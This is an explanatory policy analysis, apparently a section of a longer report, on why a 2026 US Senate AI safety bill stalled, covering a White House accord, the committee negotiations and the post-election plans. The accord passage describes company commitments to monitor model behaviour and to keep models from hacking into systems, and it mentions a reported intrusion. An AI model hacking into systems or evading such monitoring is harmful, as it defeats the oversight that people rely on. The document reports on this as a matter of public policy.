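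The objection does not show how many senators would have voted for the bill. Warner said that he had not talked to any member of either party who thought Congress could stand still, but it is much easier to agree that Congress must act than to vote for a particular board with specific powers. Warner probably expected an objection. He risked little by asking for consent, and Cruz had to block a safety bill in public five weeks before an election.

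Afterwards Warner promised to keep pushing and said he expected Congress to be away until after November 3, Belmore reported. Schatz wanted the Senate to come back early if AI caused a "catastrophic event" before the election, and otherwise to take up the issue in the lame-duck session.

### The accord signed the same day

While senators argued over Warner's bill, Trump and Johnson met technology executives for lunch at the White House. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) lists who signed the document that Trump published that evening. The signers were Trump, Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which had become part of his company SpaceX. Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but Amazon was not among the six companies.

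The White House released the document as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but Trump posted it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". In the accord, "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains. It does not refer to the far more powerful systems that Sanders wanted to ban.

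The companies made four voluntary commitments. They would adopt controls to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, and give oversight staff enough power to keep models from hacking into systems. Outsiders would assess the controls, and an independent committee of each company's board would review reports on progress, according to Duball.

The White House announced no means of enforcing the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". Asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people," Roll Call reported. He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse. Duball noted that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which is best placed to hold a company to a voluntary commitment because it can sometimes treat a broken public promise as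 a deceptive business practice.

The signatories left room for a law, agreeing that their commitments might eventually belong in legislation or regulation. Zuckerberg told reporters the accord was "a start", and Amodei said ways to deal with AI's "very real risks" were still under discussion.

Trump then set up a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members also included Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reported that the task force's chairs and the companies agreed on deadlines for the four commitments only on December 3, more than two months after the signing.

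### Whether the accord weakened the case for a law

The accord did not cause the stall in the Senate talks. Everett and Gold had reported the standstill before dawn on September 29, hours before the executives met Trump. But Johnson had announced two weeks earlier that he and the president were summoning the executives, so some Republicans may already have been waiting for the outcome of the meeting.

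The commitments signed on September 29 gave opponents of a bill a better argument, since until then they could say only that companies were able to regulate themselves. Johnson cited the commitments the same day. When reporters asked about legislation, he praised the industry's "robust internal controls and layers of internal and external review" and offered only further deliberation.

Opinion outside government was not simply for or against regulation. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, called the accord a positive step in many ways but said it left questions unanswered. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argued that the accord would need binding enforcement or federal oversight to back it.

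Industry self-regulation and government oversight can work together, as they do in nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American utilities founded an institute to inspect one another's plants. Its inspectors know the industry well, and a poor rating can raise a plant's insurance costs. But the institute has always worked alongside a federal regulator that can shut down a reactor. Operators that ignore the institute are still subject to that regulator, while no comparable authority oversees AI companies that ignore the accord.

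The accord is weakest when safety would cost a company money. Suppose an auditor tells a company that its new model needs three more months of work, and a competitor is about to release a similar one. The company can wait and lose customers, or release the model and explain later. Coxon had resigned over this kind of pressure. A law that imposed a waiting period or allowed releases to be blocked would make it easier to wait, because the competitor would have to obey it too.

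Internal controls also depend on managers who listen. According to Duball, *The New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI had ignored employees' concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face intrusion. If the report is right, OpenAI already had people who could see the danger, and more internal review would have helped only if the reviewers had the authority to stop the tests.

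Companies face some legal risk even without a new law. OpenAI was being sued in California over the intrusion, and Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that harm caused by its models could bring "significant and unpredictable legal claims". These risks give both companies a reason to take the accord seriously, but they do not provide the government with access to models before release, which was central to Warner's bill.

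The accord could eventually make a law easier to pass. It follows the route Tillis had described, and it gives Congress a set of rules that six large companies have already accepted. Three days after the signing, *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reported that industry leaders were bracing for Democrats to take control of Congress.

The timing was bad for the draft, though, because the companies have until December 31 to hire their auditors and the current Congress ends on January 3. Senators who wanted to see whether voluntary audits worked before voting for compulsory ones would have no results until after the bill had expired.

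## Reaching a committee vote before the election, and why the talks stalled

The senators did not reach a committee vote before the election, although it was the easiest step toward making the bill law. They needed only a finished text and a session on Cruz's calendar, and could hold the vote without Democratic support, Senate floor time or Trump's approval.

### From July to the September 29 standstill

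In July, Cruz was considering holding a markup of AI bills on the 29th, IAPP reported, but the committee had not officially scheduled one. The leading candidate for the markup at the time was Blackburn's package of children's safety rules and preemption. She and Cruz discussed it with Trump at the White House on July 20 but did not get a final endorsement. Cruz then called off the markup he had planned to hold before the August recess.

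On July 30 Klobuchar told a Senate hearing that she and Thune would advance a bill on AI risks "immediately" after the recess, according to *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor* (Whitford, 2026). She said this almost six weeks before Coxon resigned from Anthropic, so the plan to move a bill in September predated the resignation.

By September 10, Gold's sources were saying that the Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune bill was the only one with a chance before 2027 and that the senators might introduce it the following week. Klobuchar told Gold that "it's clear we need to act now and not wait".

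About 24 hours later, Semafor published Gold's article on renewed disagreements. The talks probably did not collapse in a day. Cantwell had posted her concerns on September 9, before either article appeared, and the second headline said disagreements had reemerged, which implies they were not new. Gold may have spoken to more hopeful sources for the first article. Even in her second article, she called the bill the most likely vehicle for action that year.

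On September 15 Thune told reporters he was still working with Klobuchar on what he considered the "right approach". He then wondered whether the bill would get traction "with everything going on right now", Roll Call reported. Cruz said the same day that his committee was "working hard" on a possible AI markup.

The next morning Everett and Gold said the chance of action before the election was essentially gone. Kennedy planned to ask for unanimous consent that day to pass his own bill, which would give companies, not the government, control of an AI shutdown mechanism. He thought no other AI bill could pass before the election, and probably not in the lame-duck session either.

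KFGO still described the proposal as under negotiation on September 19. But by September 28, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

On September 29 Cruz and Klobuchar told Everett and Gold that the talks were at a standstill and that the committee would not act before the election. Cruz said he wanted to move forward, but "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill". He added, "I'm frustrated by that." It was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill by then.

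### The working days that remained

As of July 21, the Senate and House had 33 shared working days left in 2026, by IAPP's count. That total included the lame-duck session, so fewer than 33 remained before the election.

The Senate had three weeks between its summer recess and the campaign, from September 14 to October 2, with at most 15 weekdays. Senators usually arrive on Monday evening and leave on Thursday, so they had perhaps 11 or 12 working days. Fourteen weekdays remained when Thune expressed his doubt on September 15, and four remained on September 29, counting those days themselves.

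A markup can take a single morning. In July 2024 the Commerce Committee approved S. 3312 and several other AI bills in one session. Three weeks was therefore enough time for a committee vote if the negotiators finished their text in the first or second week, but probably not enough to pass a contested bill in both chambers.

### What the explanations have to cover

The committee did not vote before the election. The senators also failed to introduce a bill in mid-September, when Gold's sources thought they might, and by early December there was no public sign of a lame-duck markup. The table shows how well each common explanation fits these outcomes.

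| Explanation | No bill introduced in mid-September | No committee vote before the election | No sign of a lame-duck markup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement over terms | Fits well if the three sponsors disagreed | Fits well | Fits well |
| Too little time | Fits poorly | Fits partly | Fits partly |
| White House opposition | Fits partly, but disagreements came first | Fits partly | Fits well |
| Company objections | Possible, but the date is unknown | Possible | Possible |
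| Election incentives | Fits poorly | Fits partly | Fits well |

### Disagreement over the terms

This is the reason Cruz gave on the record, and it fits the order of events. Before Trump attacked AI regulation, and while the Senate still had all three weeks left, Gold reported disagreements over how far the bill should go. Rozen reported that the senators were still debating the terms on September 14.

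The three sponsors did not introduce a bill, although any senator can do so without the committee's approval. Cantwell's objections could have prevented a bipartisan markup, but they could not have stopped the sponsors from filing their text. The simplest explanation is that the three had not agreed among themselves. They may also have wanted more support first, since a bill with only three sponsors can look weak.

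Cruz's comments on Warner's bill suggest where the disagreement lay. On the day Semafor reported the standstill, he told the Senate that Warner's bill would give the Commerce Department too much authority and that a federal standard had to deal with state laws. If he took the same positions in private, he and Klobuchar would have had trouble agreeing on the blocking power and on how much state law to override. This is an inference from his criticism of another senator's bill.

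Cruz's explanation is also vague, because "bipartisan agreement" could mean a deal with Klobuchar, with Cantwell or with most of the committee's Democrats. He had a reason to describe the problem this way, since it drew attention away from Republicans who did not want a bill at all. Klobuchar confirmed that the talks had stalled, but that doesn't mean she agreed with him about the cause.

The talks stopped at the end of September because the parties still hadn't resolved a weeks-long disagreement in time for the last committee session before the election. In the spring, an unresolved dispute would have delayed the bill by only a month.

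### Too little time

Barrasso pointed to the tight timetable, and Scott listed other work the Senate had not finished. Both were talking about passing a law, and they were probably right about that. Their argument is weaker against a committee vote, which would not have used any floor time.

Everyone involved also knew the calendar on September 10. If Gold's sources thought the bill could come out the following week, they thought there was enough time to finish it. Expectations changed over the next three weeks, even though nothing unexpected happened to the calendar.

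Congress can also move quickly just before an election. In 2008 the Treasury asked for a $700 billion rescue of the financial system on September 20, and President George W. Bush signed it into law on October 3, a month before the election, even though the House had rejected an earlier version. But Bush and the leaders of both parties supported that law, and markets were falling. In 2026 only some of the leaders wanted an AI law, and the president did not.

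The senators had no spare weeks in September to resolve a dispute, partly because Klobuchar and Thune had waited until after the recess to advance their bill and Cruz had cancelled the July session.

### Opposition from the White House

Trump called the danger from AI a hoax on September 14, and a day later Thune was publicly less confident. The timing is consistent with Trump having influenced him. Thune's phrase "everything going on right now" could well have included the president's posts, but it could equally have meant the crowded schedule.

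There is better evidence that Cruz cared about Trump's view. In July, IAPP judged that Cruz would probably need the administration's approval before he could confidently bring Blackburn's package to the committee. That package was a different and much broader bill, but if Cruz wanted Trump's approval for it, he had at least as much reason to want it for new duties on AI companies. A Republican who voted for the safety bill in committee would have been opposing Trump shortly before an election, for a bill that might never become law.

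The main evidence against this explanation is that the disagreements came before Trump's posts. Cantwell objected on September 9, and Gold's article appeared on September 11, three days before the posts. Thune and Cruz also said after the posts that they were still working on the bill. On September 29 Cruz blamed the lack of bipartisan agreement and did not mention Trump, though a Republican chair would be unlikely to blame his own president in public.

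White House opposition therefore probably made compromise less worthwhile, rather than causing the initial problems in the talks. To reach a deal, Cruz would have had to accept duties on companies and Democrats would have had to accept preemption, for a bill that Trump might veto.

### Company objections

Around October 23, Newsquawk relayed a claim that Anthropic's objections had put a near agreement on hold. This is the only explanation for the stalled talks that depends entirely on anonymous sources.

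The date of the dispute is unknown, so it may be unrelated to the September standstill. If the senators came close to a deal in October, they must have resumed talks after September 29. That would be a good sign for the bill, because it would mean the September disagreements were not permanent.

### Election incentives

No public statement from the negotiators suggests that Democrats were deliberately delaying a compromise until after the November 3 election. A party that expects to win does have a reason to wait, since it could then write the bill itself. In July, according to IAPP, House Democrats were already discussing an AI group for their possible majority, though nobody knew whether they would win one.

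Klobuchar's incentives are harder to judge. She won the Democratic nomination for governor of Minnesota on August 11 with 89.1 percent of the vote, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amy Klobuchar wins Democratic gubernatorial nomination in Minnesota* (2026). Campaigning at home must have taken time away from the talks in Washington. But a bipartisan AI bill would have helped her campaign, and if she expected to leave the Senate, she had good reason to finish the bill before she went.

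Other politicians had to consider voters who cared about the subject. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) noted in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that over half of midterm voters told exit pollsters that AI and data centers had played a major or even crucial part in their choice. The question combined the two subjects, so the result can't show how many of these voters were thinking about catastrophic risks and how many about electricity bills.

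The incentive to wait grew much stronger once Democrats had won. The 2024 election is a close precedent, with the parties reversed. A week after it, Axios (2024) wrote that Republicans had little incentive to strike AI deals with Democrats when they could wait until they had control. A month later, Schumer complained that Senate Republicans had walked away.

Waiting is not obviously the better choice for Democrats this time. If they think the senators' draft is worth 60 percent as much as a bill they would write themselves, they should refuse it only if they put the chance of passing their own bill above 60 percent. This holds even if the draft has little chance in December, because they could try again in January if it failed. Trump can veto their bill until his term ends in January 2029, so 60 percent looks optimistic. Democrats may also value things besides the text of a law, such as credit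 for passing it or an issue for the next campaign.

Republicans face a similar choice. December is the last time Thune and Cruz can decide what the Senate considers, so it is their best chance to get a preemption clause they like. But Trump can veto any Democratic bill they dislike, so they risk little by letting the draft expire.

### The bill in the lame duck

By early December, there was no public sign that Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune had introduced a bill, that Cruz had held the markup he had mentioned in September, or that any of the three had tried to attach the draft to the annual defense bill.

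The defense bill was the most promising route. Congress usually finishes it in December, so a bill attached to it would need no floor time of its own, and Trump would have to veto the whole defense bill to stop it. But the negotiators would still have had to agree on a text and get the leaders of the armed services committees to accept it. Republicans had failed to put AI preemption into the previous year's defense bill. Cruz would also have been in an awkward position, because he had told the Senate on September 29 that Congress should not pass AI laws hastily or in a closed manner, and adding one late to a huge defense bill would do both.

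The Senate had almost no time left to pass an ordinary bill. If the committee approved a text on Thursday, December 10, Thune could file the first motion to end debate on Monday, December 14. The Senate would vote on it on Wednesday, and opponents could prolong debate until Thursday. Thune would then file a second motion, and the Senate would vote on it on Monday, December 21. Opponents could delay the final vote until December 22.

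The House would also have to pass the same text on December 22. If it passed later, Trump could let the bill die without signing or vetoing it, because his ten days to act would run past the end of this Congress on January 3. Any illness, amendment or early departure for Christmas would break this schedule.

In early December, during the lame-duck session, senators questioned Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, who acknowledged that smugglers had taken the company's AI chips to China. But Democrats were looking to the Congress that starts in January to prevent the worst harms from AI, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026).

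### Who controls the Senate from January 2027

Democrats won both chambers on November 3. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote in a November 19 letter that his party could hold as many as 56 Senate seats, nine more than before (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He also mentioned wins in Kansas, Mississippi and Texas, where Democrats had not won a Senate race for decades.

With 56 seats, a united Democratic party would need four Republicans to end debate on a bill. In September, seven Republican senators had supported some form of AI safety legislation. Tillis is retiring and Blackburn ran for governor of Tennessee, which leaves Thune, Cruz, Hawley, Kennedy and Young. Democrats could reach 60 votes if four of these five agreed to the same bill. That would still be difficult because the five want quite different things, but it would be much easier than finding the 13 Republicans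 the draft needed in the old Senate.

A veto would be a bigger problem. Democrats would need 11 Republicans to override one in the Senate, plus a two-thirds vote in the House.

The Commerce Committee will also change, with Cantwell as its likely chair. Even if Thune and Cruz bring their draft back in January, she can start from her own framework and treat theirs as a list of provisions some Republicans once considered.

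At the end of November, Democrats had still not chosen a majority leader, who would schedule the Senate's votes. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland was challenging Schumer for the post.

### Whether Klobuchar stays in the Senate

Minnesota lets a senator run for governor without resigning, according to CBS News' *What happens if Sen. Amy Klobuchar runs for Minnesota governor*. FOX 13's *Amy Klobuchar is running for Minnesota governor* said that Klobuchar would resign from the Senate if she won and remain a senator if she lost. Both articles were published before the vote.

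If Klobuchar won, either she or Tim Walz, the departing governor, could choose her temporary replacement in the Senate, according to the Star Tribune's *What happens to Amy Klobuchar’s U.S. Senate seat*. Both are Democrats, so the party would probably keep the seat until a special election. The winner would serve the rest of Klobuchar's term, which ends in January 2031.

Klobuchar could keep negotiating through the lame-duck session whether she won or lost the governor's race, because Minnesota's next governor takes office on January 4, the day after this Congress ends and the draft expires. The result matters more for any attempt to revive the bill. Thune worked with her on S. 3312 as well as on the draft, and another Democrat would have to build that relationship with him.

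### The debate over a new AI committee

While the talks were failing, other Democrats had begun to argue that the Senate needed a new body for AI. On September 29, the day the talks were reported to be at a standstill, Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan select committee. He said Congress needed a dedicated institution to keep pace with the technology (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*).

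Ruben Gallego of Arizona had also asked Senate leaders for such a committee. His office said he wanted it to hold hearings on threats to national security and examine AI's effects on workers, children, elections and energy use, so catastrophic risk would be one of many subjects.

After the election, the idea became part of the leadership contest. Hickenlooper wrote to Schumer and Van Hollen on November 19 that the next majority leader should have a "day-one plan for responsible regulation". He wanted outside evaluation of AI models, protection against cyber and biological risks, and clear rules to hold companies accountable. He also suggested that Congress consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable versions of themselves. He wrote that a select committee could complement the existing committees.

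A day later, the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were debating how to set up guardrails quickly in the next Congress.

Van Hollen answered Hickenlooper with his own plan, which Giella (2026) described on November 23 in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*. Van Hollen would bring bipartisan AI bills to the Senate floor, set up a joint committee, and have the existing committees oversee the industry. He also supported requiring independent evaluation of leading AI companies and making developers liable for harm their products cause.

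The choice between a select and a joint committee is partly about speed. The Senate can create a select committee by itself, but a joint committee has members from both chambers and needs the House to agree. That agreement should be easier to get with Democrats in charge of both chambers, and a joint committee could help the House and Senate avoid passing different bills.

Whether the new committee could approve legislation and send it to the floor matters more for an AI safety bill. Some such committees, like the Senate's committee on aging, can only hold hearings and publish reports. But from 1946 to 1977, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy wrote nearly all of the country's nuclear legislation, and its members became experts on a technology that few others in Congress understood. Critics came to see it as too close to the industry and the agency it oversaw, and Congress abolished it.

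An AI committee that could only hold hearings would leave the bill with Cantwell. One that could approve bills might spend months arguing over jurisdiction with the Commerce, Energy, Intelligence and Homeland Security committees. Democrats who want a law early in 2027 would do better to let the Commerce Committee start at once and use the new committee for oversight, which is close to what Hickenlooper and Van Hollen proposed.

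Hickok and Rotenberg, of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, were more worried about secrecy. They wrote that Schumer had made a consequential mistake in 2023, when he was majority leader, by doing much of the Senate's work on AI behind closed doors. They had objected to his off-the-record meetings at the time. Their criticism also applies to Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune, whose draft was available to AI companies and advocacy groups but not to the public. Private talks can make compromise easier, but after several weeks the three senators had neither a bill nor a published text that a new majority could take up.

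Hickenlooper's letter does not mention state laws, which may be the hardest issue to settle with Republicans. Cruz had said in September that a federal standard must deal with state laws. If Democrats want four Republican votes in 2027, they will probably have to negotiate over preemption again.
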